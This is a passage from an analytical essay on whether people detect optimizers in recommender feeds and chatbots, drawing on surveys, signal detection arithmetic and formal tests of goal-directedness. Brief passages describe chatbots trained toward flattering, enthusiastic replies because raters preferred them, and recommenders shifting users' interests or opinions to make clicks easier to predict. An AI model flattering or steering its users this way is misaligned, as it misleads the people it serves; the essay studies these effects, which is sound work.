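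The correlation between seeing agents and believing conspiracy theories doesn't show which comes first. A readiness to see agents might make conspiracy theories more plausible, or people who believe that powerful groups secretly run things might learn to look for intentions everywhere. It also doesn't show whether believers need less evidence to call an event intended or are worse at telling intended events from unintended ones.

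In the chasing experiment, participants who reported spiritual or supernatural experiences were worse at detecting the wolf, and age, education and general religious belief did not explain the difference. The researchers attribute this to a type of hyperactive agency detection. Someone who suspects too many discs might well flee the wrong ones and run into the real wolf. But someone who just found the motions hard to tell apart would also be caught. Experimenters could separate these explanations by including trials without a wolf and asking participants whether one was present.

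If over-attribution does go with poor detection, the people most inclined to suspect hidden influence may not be the best at finding optimizers.

### Inferring the wrong agent

The agents in these experiments are nearly all people or resemble people. Fred has a name and moves himself, and conspirators are human by definition. In Morewedge's ultimatum game, stingy offers made players more likely to think a human, rather than a computer, had made them. If people generally respond to bad outcomes this way, a user whose posts suddenly get no attention may become more certain that someone at the company dislikes her and less likely to consider the ranking software.

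Her conclusion is hard to score because she is right that something selects which posts people see but wrong about what it is. Similarly, a radiologist might correctly say that a scan contains a tumour but circle healthy tissue. Whether that counts as a hit depends on whether the task was to detect the tumour or to locate it.

Suppose researchers show people 100 feeds that an algorithm ranks and 100 that nothing steers. Participants suspect that something is steering 60 of the ranked feeds and 20 of the others. In both groups, they blame a person four times out of five and software the rest of the time. The formulas used earlier then give two different descriptions of the same answers:

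| What counts as "yes" | Ranked feeds | Unsteered feeds | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Something is steering this" | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| "Software is steering this" | 12% | 4% | 0.58 | +1.46 |

People detect most optimizers and are only slightly strict by the broader question, but they miss 88% of them by the narrower one. Someone could accurately cite all the imaginary employees as evidence that people over-detect agents, or the 88% as evidence that people miss optimizers.

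People who infer a human agent are sometimes at least partly right. Managers chose the measure that a recommender raises, and *The ground of optimization* would allow them to count as part of the optimizing system. A viewer who thinks the company wants them to keep watching may therefore be quite right, but one who thinks somebody there picked the video for them is probably wrong, because the software chose it without anyone looking.

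The existing experiments don't show how often people make this substitution, because most didn't offer a process as an option. Schachner and Kim's participants could choose between a rolling ball and Fred, a character with a mind of his own. An experiment could add a third option, such as a machine that tries out sequences of notes and keeps whichever makes listeners stay longest. If participants chose Fred for melodies that only the machine had produced, they would have noticed that something was selecting the notes but missed the optimizer. The experiment would also need melodies that Fred had chosen, because participants who always chose the machine would be right about its melodies without being able to tell the two apart.

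## Whether people notice optimizers in software

People can notice the optimizer behind a feed in three ways. They can know that software selects what they see. They can know what its engineers trained it to increase, such as minutes watched. Or they can treat it as something that pursues that aim, expecting that if they stop clicking on celebrity gossip, it will find something else to keep them watching. A person can notice the optimizer in one of these ways and miss it in another. A video maker who thinks the algorithm is punishing him believes it has an aim but is wrong about what the aim is. An engineer may know the exact measure and still think of the software as a sorting routine. Most of the direct evidence concerns only whether people know that software selects what they see.

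### Sarah's post

The best-known study, *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, 2015), interviewed only 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. According to Social Science Space, the interviews ran from April to November 2013, when Facebook was already filtering its news feed. The researchers asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story visible to all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's own feed.

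Twenty-five of the 40 participants, or 62.5%, believed that everything their friends posted reached their Facebook feed. If they missed a story, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other 15 knew that something filtered the posts. All but one of the 40 used Facebook at least once a day, so the 25 were familiar with the site. Social Science Space describes them as "not aware or uncertain", a weaker claim than the paper's, and some of them may have had doubts.

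Asking about Sarah was a good method because the question doesn't mention software, so it didn't hint at filtering to people who had never thought about it. But every participant had a filtered feed, which meant the study couldn't measure how often people believe a feed is filtered when it isn't. Someone who assumed that every list on every website was filtered would have counted as aware.

Most of the 15 had worked out for themselves that the feed was filtered. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that hundreds of friends must post too much for one feed. Only three had heard about the filter from other people or the news. The feed therefore contained evidence of selection, at least for users who made the right comparison.

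If people learn to expect optimizers mainly by being surprised, then years of scrolling should teach them little. Eslami and colleagues' results mostly fit this. Aware and unaware users didn't differ noticeably in how long they had been members, how many friends they had, or how much of their friends' output Facebook showed them, but aware users were more active. All seven people who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, and Facebook shows such managers how many people each post reaches. All six people who had never adjusted their feed settings were unaware. Aware users also visited more often, 27 times a day on average compared with 7, so exposure may have helped a little.

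Causation could also run the other way, since people who know about a filter have a reason to look for its settings. The result for settings was strong, but the differences in visits, posting and page management were barely significant (p = .03 to .04) in a sample of 40 people compared on seven features.

The researchers then showed participants two columns, one with everything their friends had posted and one with the stories Facebook had put in their feed. Fifteen of the 25 unaware participants were very surprised by how much longer the first column was. One of them compared it to waking up in *The Matrix*. The display had no face, voice or lifelike motion, yet people noticed the selection once they could see what was missing. This supports the suggestion that users overlook a recommender more because they can't see its effects than because it has no body. It isn't a clean test, though,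 because the column labels more or less revealed the selection.

Before they saw the columns, participants had explained the missing stories in several ways. Seven assumed that the hidden friends didn't post. One thought a friend with family problems had closed her account. Others concluded that a friend had chosen not to share stories with them because they weren't close. All of them missed the software, but only the last group inferred that someone was deliberately keeping something from them. Being more suspicious of hidden intentions would not have helped that group, because they already suspected a hidden intention but attributed it to the wrong agent. Eslami and colleagues don't say how many people did this.

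Learning about the filter didn't always make people think of software either. One participant said it felt as if "someone was deciding what I wanted to see". She was partly right, because Facebook's employees had decided how the ranking would work, but no employee was going through her friends' posts.

### How many people know now

Surveys have since covered far more people, usually by asking them directly. Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021), in *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, asked a web panel in Norway how familiar they were with the use of algorithms to present recommendations, advertisements and content such as social media posts. The survey had 1,558 respondents in 2016 and 1,624 in 2018. The table gives the share who reported no familiarity at all.

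| Group | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Ages 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Ages 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Ages 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| No higher education | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Long higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

A fall of 17.6 points in two years is far too fast for any evolved mechanism to have changed, so people must have learned. Gran and colleagues suggest that they may have learned from news coverage. The EU's new privacy law took effect in May 2018, and that spring the press reported that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on 50 million Facebook users. The survey can't confirm this explanation. Much of the learning was also shallow, since an 8-point rise in the share reporting "low" familiarity accounts for almost half of the fall.

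These answers also depend on how people understand the word "algorithm," which Gran and colleagues chose to use in the question. They point out that people may know algorithms by another name, or claim to know about them when they don't. Someone who has noticed that YouTube "keeps giving me chess" might truthfully answer that she knows nothing about algorithms. Education may therefore have affected people's vocabulary more than it affected what they noticed on the screen.

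More recent figures are much higher. In Ofcom's *Adults media use and attitudes report 2025*, 85% of internet users in the UK claimed to know that algorithms tailor content online, up from 81% in 2023. The gap between this figure and the Illinois one doesn't measure how much awareness has grown, because the countries, samples and questions differ. But the claim that most people don't know that software selects what they see is out of date, at least for the UK.

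The Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms (2025)* summarises a survey by the consumer group Euroconsumers of 3,351 people aged 12 to 17 in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, in which 42% reported not noticing that algorithms shape their feeds. This needn't conflict with Ofcom's 85%, because a teenager can know that TikTok uses an algorithm and still not think about it while watching. Crook's argument is about what people recognise while using a system, so the 42% may be closer to what he means than the 85%.

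Neither figure measures how well people can tell a ranked feed from an unranked one. Even if we generously assume that Ofcom's respondents would say "an algorithm chose this" about 85% of the ranked feeds they saw, we would also need to know how often they would say it about chronological feeds. The table uses three made-up rates for this.

| Ranked feeds | Chronological feeds | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
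| 85% | 10% | 2.32 | +0.12 |
| 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| 85% | 85% | 0 | −1.04 |

People in the bottom row have learned that algorithms are everywhere but can't detect any. An awareness campaign that moved people into this row would look like a great success in a survey.

A better test is within reach. At the time of Eslami and colleagues' study, Facebook let users switch between "Top Stories" and "Most Recent". Experimenters could show someone her own feed in both versions, side by side and without labels, and ask which one software had ranked. She has to pick one, so her general readiness to suspect algorithms no longer matters. If she has no preference for the left or right side, the formula for such a choice is

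d′ = √2 × z(proportion correct)

A person who picks correctly 76% of the time has a d′ of about 1, and one who picks correctly half the time has a d′ of 0.

### Knowing what a feed is for

Far less is known about whether users understand what a recommender is designed to increase. In mid-2018 the Pew Research Center found that 53% of American adults who used Facebook did not understand well why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't (Meyer, 2018). This finding comes closer to the question, but "why" is ambiguous. A user could answer that a post appeared because she had liked the last one from the same friend, or because Facebook earns money when she keeps scrolling.

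The first answer describes an input to the software, and the second describes an aim. The aware participants in Eslami and colleagues' study mostly talked about inputs. They thought that visiting a friend's page brought more of that friend's posts, or that a picture with a comment under it would reach more people. Such rules can be correct and useful without revealing the feed's aim. Suppose the software ranks posts by predicted minutes of reading, and comments predict minutes. A woman who knows only that comments matter may write angry replies under posts she hates, hoping to see fewer of them, and get more. She could have predicted this if she had known the aim.

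In the Euroconsumers survey, 57% of teenagers said that algorithms made them spend more time online than they intended. These teenagers were aware of an effect, but they could have given the same answer whether they thought the software was built to produce the extra time or that the extra time was an accident of its being good at finding funny videos. The question also mentioned algorithms. Some of the teenagers might have blamed boredom if they had simply been asked why they stayed online too long.

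People can also know that something happens without knowing how. Digital Content Next, summarising Ofcom's 2026 findings, reports that 89% of users know that companies collect their data but only 31% can identify how. These figures don't measure whether people know what a recommender increases, but they are a reason not to treat general awareness as understanding.

There is even less evidence on whether people treat a recommender as something that pursues an aim. Eslami and colleagues heard back from 30 of their 40 participants two to six months after the interviews. Twenty-one said they had begun to manipulate what they saw, mainly through the settings or by changing how they interacted with friends. Some "liked" fewer posts because of what a like might lead them to see later, and others "liked" more to keep seeing a friend's posts. This looks like dealing with an agent, but it could equally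 be dealing with a machine that follows fixed rules, as when people learn which lift button to press.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt if its actions had different effects. Researchers could use this definition to test how users picture their feeds, by asking what would happen if the site stopped recording likes. Users who imagine a fixed rule should expect the posts to become less personal, while those who imagine a system pursuing their attention should expect it to turn to other signals, such as how long they pause over each post. The second answer would be right if the company kept training the system, and users could give it without using the word "agent".

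Heavier use doesn't reliably bring better understanding. Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, surveyed 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 in May 2025 and combined their awareness of recommendation algorithms and knowledge of how they work into one score. Heavier users of social media scored lower, whereas earlier surveys, like the Illinois interviews, had found the opposite. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds take them for granted. It may also be that nearly all young adults now know that algorithms select their posts, so differences in the score mostly reflect how well they understand the algorithms. Because the score combines awareness and knowledge, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

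Participants with higher scores considered social media less reliable, but they were also less willing to correct or report misinformation. Chung proposes that they had become cynical and thought their efforts would change nothing, though the survey didn't measure cynicism and can't show what caused what. The finding is weak evidence against Crook's prediction that people who recognise an agent will take more care, because knowing how a feed works isn't the kind of recognition he means, and reporting a false post does little to protect anyone from a recommender.

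Knowing about algorithms does not make everyone suspicious of them. In an earlier article on the Norwegian data, *To be or not to be algorithm aware*, Gran, Booth and Bucher (2020) sorted people into six types, including "affirmative" and "critical" users. In a summary of that article, also titled *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, Grant (2021) notes that people who reported more awareness held more definite attitudes to recommendations, some positive and some negative.

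### Why talking software is different

Language models, like recommenders, have no body, yet people readily describe them as knowing, deciding and wanting things. Macrine attributes this to their fluent speech and to replies that fit what the user has just said. A recommender's feed provides neither in a form that resembles conversation. It responds to its user, but the response may be a slightly different mix of videos a day later.

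The force that a fitting reply used to have is easy to express as a likelihood ratio. Suppose that people give a sensible answer to an unexpected question 90% of the time, and that the programs of 1990 did so once in 10,000 tries. The ratio is then

0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000

so one sensible answer was overwhelming evidence of a person. If a chatbot also manages 90%, the ratio is 1, and the answer is no evidence either way. Someone who still reacts as if the ratio were 9,000 is using a rule that worked well until recently.

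Macrine calls this reaction the optimal response of a brain adapted to an older world. That explains a first impression better than it explains her main concern, why the impression survives when users know they are talking to software. An ideal reasoner who knew this would drop the inference. The impression must therefore be partly independent of what the person believes, as when two lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Her prediction about chatbots depends on this independence, which experimenters could test by varying a system's fluency separately from what they tell people about it.

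Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the same reaction "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They trace the idea that language reveals a mind to Descartes, who thought the only reliable outward sign of thought was the apt use of words in endlessly varied situations. No machine of his day could meet that standard. The early chatbot ELIZA fooled some users with very simple tricks. Freire and colleagues cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever for the view that this illusion quickly wears off, but the impression that a language model is an agent does not.

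Freire and colleagues say that some psychological descriptions of AI systems may turn out to be justified, although calling the reaction pareidolia makes it sound like a mistake by definition. Unlike a cloud's resemblance to a face, which has nothing to do with faces, a chatbot's sensible answer comes from a system that reliably produces sensible answers. A user who concludes from such an answer that the system can pick out what her question was about is right.

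An experiment reported in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* suggests that text alone can affect how much agency people see. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people translations from a tool with no avatar, voice, personality or back-and-forth conversation. Some participants saw translations of simple stories and others of difficult literary and philosophical prose, with the original alongside. The translation was either a very readable one by a language model or the same one after the researchers had revised it to keep more of the original.

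For the simple stories, people rated the more faithful translations higher in quality. For the difficult prose, quality ratings didn't reliably differ between the two versions. Ratings of the tool's intelligence and agency (humanlike abilities to understand, anticipate and plan) followed a similar pattern for both kinds of text. The interface was the same throughout, so the difference for the simple stories came from the words. Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, since the version written to be easy to read was rated lower. Perhaps people saw more agency where they could check that the output matched the input, which would fit Macrine's second signal, but the analysis of agency was exploratory and didn't test that idea.

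The more faithful versions were also the ones that human researchers had edited. Participants thought the software had produced them, so they credited a program with understanding that partly came from people. Facebook users made the reverse mistake when they blamed their friends for what an algorithm had done.

Better performance made the translator seem more like an agent, but it may not do the same for a recommender. A reader can see that a translation was hard to produce, but a feed doesn't show the thousands of videos that the software didn't select.

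Grammar may add to the difference. Freire and colleagues point out that in a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb presents the software as a speaker. They think this could strengthen the impression of agency, but they don't consider it the main cause. When people talk about feeds, they say that a video "came up" or that their feed is "full of football", without mentioning the software that selected the content.

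This matters for the experiments Crook cites, in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it. A description can change both the grammar and the facts it gives. Telling users that "an AI agent is trying to keep you watching" calls the software an agent and also tells them what it increases. A fair comparison would give the other group the same fact without calling the software an agent, for instance that a program ranks videos by how long it predicts users will watch them. If only the first group became more careful, the word "agent" would have made the difference, but if both did, the information would have been enough.

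It is not yet known whether language works as a cue because of evolution or upbringing. Children learn very early that voices come from people, and an adult who had learned this thoroughly might react to a chatbot as Macrine predicts. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) cite data in which younger people are more willing to attribute sentience to current AI systems, and suggest that people who grew up with talking software distinguish less firmly between people and machines. That fits the learning explanation, but people who call an AI sentient are giving an opinion, and such opinions could vary with age even if the automatic reaction to a fluent reply didn't.

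### The training behind a reply

Someone who sees an agent in a chatbot's replies already knows that software writes them, but she may not notice the optimization that shaped them. Developers typically train a chatbot first to predict text and then to produce answers that earn high ratings. The second stage is easy to overlook because the finished replies look like ordinary conversation.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot her plan for a café and it answers with enthusiasm. She might think it was impressed or being polite, or she might suspect that training favoured enthusiastic answers because raters preferred them. The first two explanations treat the chatbot as a speaker with opinions or manners, and either could satisfy her before she considers the third. In Schachner and Kim's experiment, people who could explain a scale by a rolling ball did not need Fred to explain it. Similarly, explaining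 the answer by the chatbot's opinions or manners may keep her from noticing the optimizer that shaped it.

Attributing desires to a chatbot could also help people notice the training that shaped it. A user who thinks a chatbot wants her approval may ask why it would and then consider how it was trained, while someone who regards it as a text generator might never ask.

Mao and colleagues' ratings can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities, because a person can credit a system with understanding and planning without knowing what its training rewarded. A suitable experiment would show participants replies from two versions of the same model, one trained on people's ratings and one not, and ask both how much the chatbot seemed to have a mind and why it answered as it did. The version trained without ratings is needed because a model trained only to predict text can also produce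 flattery, since people flatter each other in the text it learned from. A participant who attributed every compliment to the pursuit of high ratings would be wrong about the compliments from that version.

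## Whether missing an optimizer is an error, and what it costs

Users who see no agent in their feeds are mistaken only if the feeds contain one. Engineers can confirm that software ranks the posts, but reading the code won't settle whether that software is an agent, because people disagree about what agency requires.

### Whether there is an agent to miss

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems are agents. They count a bacterium as an agent because it keeps adjusting its movements and internal processes to its surroundings to stay alive, so they don't require consciousness for agency. In their view, AI systems only optimize outcomes that developers specified, so the systems' goal-directedness is "more apparent than real". They leave open whether future systems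 could be agents.

A bacterium didn't choose to pursue survival either; natural selection gave it that tendency. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the bacterium dies if it fails, whereas a recommender loses nothing when a viewer closes the app. That difference is real, but it doesn't make the recommender worse at holding the viewer's attention. Their complaint that AI systems don't adapt also applies better to a chatbot with fixed parameters than to a recommender that retrains on its users' reactions.

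Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, describe agency as "a determination emerging from social interactions" rather than a property of an individual. On their account, it can vary with the observer and the legal setting. If they are right, nobody can count the agents in a set of feeds and then check how many of them users noticed. Users could still judge the software differently from other people, for instance if a court treated it as acting for the company while the users treated it as a noticeboard.

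The philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of agency makes it easier to say that users have missed something. Two of the three ways he describes of predicting what a thing will do are relevant here. People who take the physical stance use the laws of physics and the thing's construction. People who take the intentional stance treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this account, attributing a goal is justified when it helps to predict behaviour. Hardly anyone could predict a chess program's next move from its circuits, but a player who assumes that it is trying to capture her queen may predict the move quite well, even though the program has no body.

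Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses Dennett's idea to define a minimal kind of goal-directedness. A system has it if it seeks certain states in many situations and maintains them despite disturbances. "Seeks" here means only that attributing the goal helps people predict, explain or control the system. A table fails because it doesn't do anything, and a pocket calculator fails because there is no state it keeps returning to. Chess programs and many systems trained by reinforcement learning pass. Dung adds that the goals consist in objective patterns of behaviour, so they don't exist only for an interpreter. Someone can therefore fail to see a real pattern.

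Goal-directedness is one of Dung's five dimensions of agency, along with autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning, and acting for reasons. A recommender's efficacy is hard to score. Dung says a system lacks even minimal efficacy if it merely presents information on which a person then acts, and a recommender only presents videos. But the outcome it increases is watching itself, so once the person watches, nobody has to do anything more to bring it about.

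*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) also treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics that increase a system's agency: people give it a goal without specifying how to reach it, it affects the world directly, it acts as if designed for a measurable objective, and it plans over long periods. For a literature review, a search engine leaves the user to choose and read the papers, whereas a more agentic system would need only the topic to complete the review. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency in this sense, because they act only within the factory and affect only the product they are making.

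Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. Engineers may set minutes watched as a recommender's goal, but they don't specify which videos it should show to achieve that. Formosa and colleagues emphasise that the engineers set the goal, while Chan and colleagues emphasise that the software finds the means. Both descriptions are correct, so the dispute is largely about whether an agent has to choose its own goals.

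### Tests that need no body

Several researchers have turned these ideas into formal tests, none of which requires a face or visible motion. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A device model describes how a system responds to each input. An agent model describes a goal and assumes that the system mostly takes the best action for reaching it. If the observer initially considers the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

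P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 0.2 under the agent model and 0.02 under the device model. If an observer initially considers the two models equally likely, the probability of an agent is then 0.2 / 0.22, or about 0.91. An observer who initially thought that 5% of such systems were agents would reach about 0.34 from the same evidence.

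Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. In their device model, the triangle reacted to whatever was in front of it and to its last move, while in their agent model it headed for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent model was about 940 times more probable than the device model. The agent model was also much more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so the method can recognize an inefficient agent. The device model was more probable when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. When the triangle moved randomly, neither model predicted its path well, but the method has no third option, so it gave a device a probability of 92%.

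In this set-up the experimenter can choose the triangle's path, so a person may have produced even the circles. The test therefore classifies behaviour but can't show who or what produced it.

Kenton and colleagues object that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as if it were trying to, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned its customers had become more price-sensitive. They therefore test instead whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects.

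MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no question with a score. They imagine a mouse with cheese on its left or right, and ask how much better one could predict its moves by assuming that it is after the cheese than by tossing a coin. They consider models of a cheese-seeking mouse at every level of competence and use the one that predicts best. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese with probability q, wherever the cheese is, the score works out as

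ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always goes toward it scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as unlikely to be an accident.

### A thermostat, a recommender and gradient descent

Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge", because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the thermostat isn't an agent when its designers are left out, because it would keep switching on the heater even if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always makes the right choice between on and off gets the highest possible score, 0.69. So does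 one that always makes the wrong choice, as it would with the altered heater. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative in such cases.

In Orseau and colleagues' paper, the closest case to a recommender is the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that picks moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. "It keeps people watching" is similarly short, so the agent model may well be the better one for a recommender too. But "it shows more of whatever the viewer watched last" is also short, and it describes the recommender as a device. Over a single evening, it might predict the viewer's feed equally well.

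Kenton and colleagues' test generally counts a recommender as an agent only when its training is included. The test can also show what the system is trying to influence. Recommenders might push people toward extreme views because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to train the system on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it gains nothing by changing them. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if engineers build the model from past users' clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would what the system learned to recommend. It would then be adapting to its own influence on people, which the test counts as trying to influence them.

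MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness could separate a ranked feed from a chronological one. Suppose a recommender repeatedly chooses between two videos and, 95% of the time, picks the one people would watch for longer. Its score for minutes watched is 0.49. A chronological feed picks the longer-watched video only half the time, provided people don't generally watch newer videos for longer, and scores 0. But it always picks the newer video, so its score for newness is 0.69. An analyst who tried every possible goal would conclude that the chronological feed was more goal-directed than the recommender. The score is informative only for a goal that somebody has a reason to care about.

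None of these papers works through plain gradient descent, but one can extend the tests to the procedure that moved the number w from 0 toward 3. The device model does better here, because the update rule predicts every value on the way exactly, while "it wants to reach 3" doesn't explain why w didn't jump straight there. Orseau and colleagues make much the same point about a falling stone. Someone who thinks it wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola.

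Kenton and colleagues' test can give the opposite result. Suppose somebody changes the program so that the error depends on −w instead of w, which makes −3 the best value. If the program recalculates the slope for the new error, as training software normally does, w moves towards −3, so the procedure has adapted. If it keeps the old slope formula, w still settles at 3, where the error is now 36. This reasoning treats the final value of w as the system's decision. If the decision is instead the rule for taking a step, nothing has adapted, because the rule is unchanged. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes.

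| System | Orseau and colleagues: does a goal explain it better? | Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt? | MacDermott and colleagues: do its choices fit a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Only with its designers | Yes, perfectly |
| Recommender with fixed parameters | Probably | Generally not | Yes, for minutes watched |
| Recommender that keeps retraining | Probably | Yes | Yes, for minutes watched |
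| Gradient descent on one number | No | Yes, if it recalculates the slope | Yes, if the only choice is up or down |

Only the recommender that keeps retraining does well on all three tests. A user who overlooks it is the hardest to excuse, although she would need to watch it for weeks to see it adapt. For the other systems, whether overlooking them counts as a miss or a correct rejection can depend on which test the researcher uses.

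This would not surprise Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any score reflects only how well a formal model fits the system. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random wandering fits the goal as well as anything else does. Similarly, if a stranded traveller will watch anything for an hour, nothing a recommender picks can change the total. Its goal-directedness score for minutes watched is therefore 0, though the same software would score highly with a viewer who could leave.

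They also ask how finely to specify a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. A recommender might be optimizing for minutes watched, advertisements seen or the chance that the viewer returns tomorrow, and if all three rise together, its behaviour won't show which one it is optimizing for. The calculation is harder still when two agents respond to each other, as two mice racing for the same cheese would. Recommenders present this difficulty too, because users respond to their feeds.

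These are good reasons not to treat a score as a fact about the software alone, but some answers are still better than others. Once an analyst specifies the goal and the situation, the feed either picks videos that people watch longer more often than chance would, or it doesn't.

### Missing the optimization itself

Even Formosa and colleagues say that AI systems optimize outcomes that their developers specified. So on their view too, a user who doesn't know that her feed does this has missed something. If the feed keeps her up until two in the morning, she loses sleep whether or not it counts as an agent. An engineer who calls the feed only a sorting procedure, and correctly predicts how it will affect viewing times, hasn't missed anything that would help him.

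So the error is better described as a mistaken expectation. The user thinks what she sees doesn't depend on how long it will hold her attention, and she would wrongly predict what would happen if her habits changed. Researchers can check such expectations without settling what an agent is. This description also excludes trivial cases such as the ball rolling into a valley, since knowing that the ball is an optimizer would not change what anyone expects it to do.

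Crook's argument would need only a small change. His fourth condition could require that the user would have been harmed less if she had known what the system was optimizing, rather than if she had recognised it as an agent. But this change drops his claim that people need to respond to the system automatically, as they do to a growling dog. If knowledge alone doesn't help them, his original version could still be right.

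A viewer can decide when to go to bed without knowing whether the software is an agent, though the answer may still matter for other questions, such as whether anyone owes it moral consideration.

### Acting cautiously without believing in more agents

Haselton and Nettle counted acting as if something were true as a way of believing it. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) argue that this confuses biased behaviour, in which people make one kind of mistake more often than the other, with biased belief, which departs systematically from what the evidence supports.

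Their example is an imaginary George Clooney in a bar. Suppose 2% of women would welcome his approach, and he knows this exactly. If a missed opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap that he needs only a 1% chance of success, he will approach every woman he meets and be rejected 98% of the time. His behaviour is extremely biased, but none of his beliefs is false. Similarly, someone who turns off autoplay in every app may think most of those apps are harmless, so her caution isn't evidence that she sees too many agents.

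McKay and Efferson show that observers can't infer the cause of cautious behaviour from the behaviour alone. A person may be cautious because she thinks the danger is likely, because she thinks missing it would be very harmful, or because she is more confident that a miss and a false alarm differ in harm at all. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, that alone favours cautious behaviour, as ordinary decision theory already predicts. To conclude that evolution also favoured biased beliefs, error management theory needs a further assumption, for instance that accurate beliefs would have required too much brain tissue. Without such an assumption, the harm of overlooking predators is a reason to expect that people run from rustles, but not that they believe most rustles are predators.

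The threshold from the earlier discussion of predators applies to feeds as well. Suppose a viewer is considering a timer that takes 10 minutes to set up. If the feed would otherwise keep her for 50 unwanted minutes, and the timer prevents all of them, going without it costs her a net 40. A false alarm costs the 10 minutes of setting up, so she should set the timer if she thinks the chance of being kept is above

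10 / (10 + 40) = 20%

The answer changes a good deal with the details:

| Timer | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Set it if the chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 10 minutes to set up and works fully | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Takes 2 minutes to set up and works fully | 2 | 48 | 4% |
| Takes 10 minutes to set up and prevents half the unwanted viewing | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Works fully, but in a false alarm also cuts off viewing worth 30 minutes to her | 40 | 40 | 50% |

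The third row matters for Crook's argument. If people who recognise an optimizer can do little to resist it, noticing it would not prevent most of the harm, so most of the harm does not come from missing it.

Suppose the viewer correctly puts the chance that the feed is harmful at 30%. She should set the fully effective ten-minute timer, and raising her estimate to 70% would not change that. But she also uses the estimate to decide whether to delete her account. If deleting it means a loss of 60 in contact with friends when the feed is harmless, and keeping it means a loss of 40 when the feed is harmful, she should delete it only if the chance of harm is above 60%. With the inflated estimate she deletes it. Because the true chance that the feed is harmless is 70%, her expected loss is 0.7 × 60 = 42, compared with 0.3 × 40 = 12 for keeping it. The inflated estimate pushes her toward caution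 in every decision that uses it, while an accurate one still lets her be cautious where caution does little harm.

### What both errors cost today

The best-documented harm from failing to notice a recommender is unwanted viewing, and even there, little evidence shows that noticing it would have helped. A change in what people want could be more serious. Chan and colleagues cite work by Krueger and colleagues showing that even a simple predictive algorithm may shift users' interests instead of getting better at predicting them. Someone whose interests had shifted might not regret it. Crook measures harm against people's higher-order goals, which he says they re-evaluate from time to time. If the feed influenced that re-evaluation, a change that the person would previously have recognised at once as harmful might not meet his conditions for harm.

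Seeing too much agency can also do harm, and one worry is misplaced trust. Chan and colleagues describe research by Robinette and colleagues in which people in emergencies followed a robot into further danger. They attribute this to people's assumption that the robot's designers were capable and responsible. If that is right, people trusted the designers rather than the robot, so the experiment is poor evidence that seeing a machine as an agent makes people trust it. It suggests instead that people can wrongly assume a machine's builders must have had their interests in mind, a mistake that users of a feed could also make.

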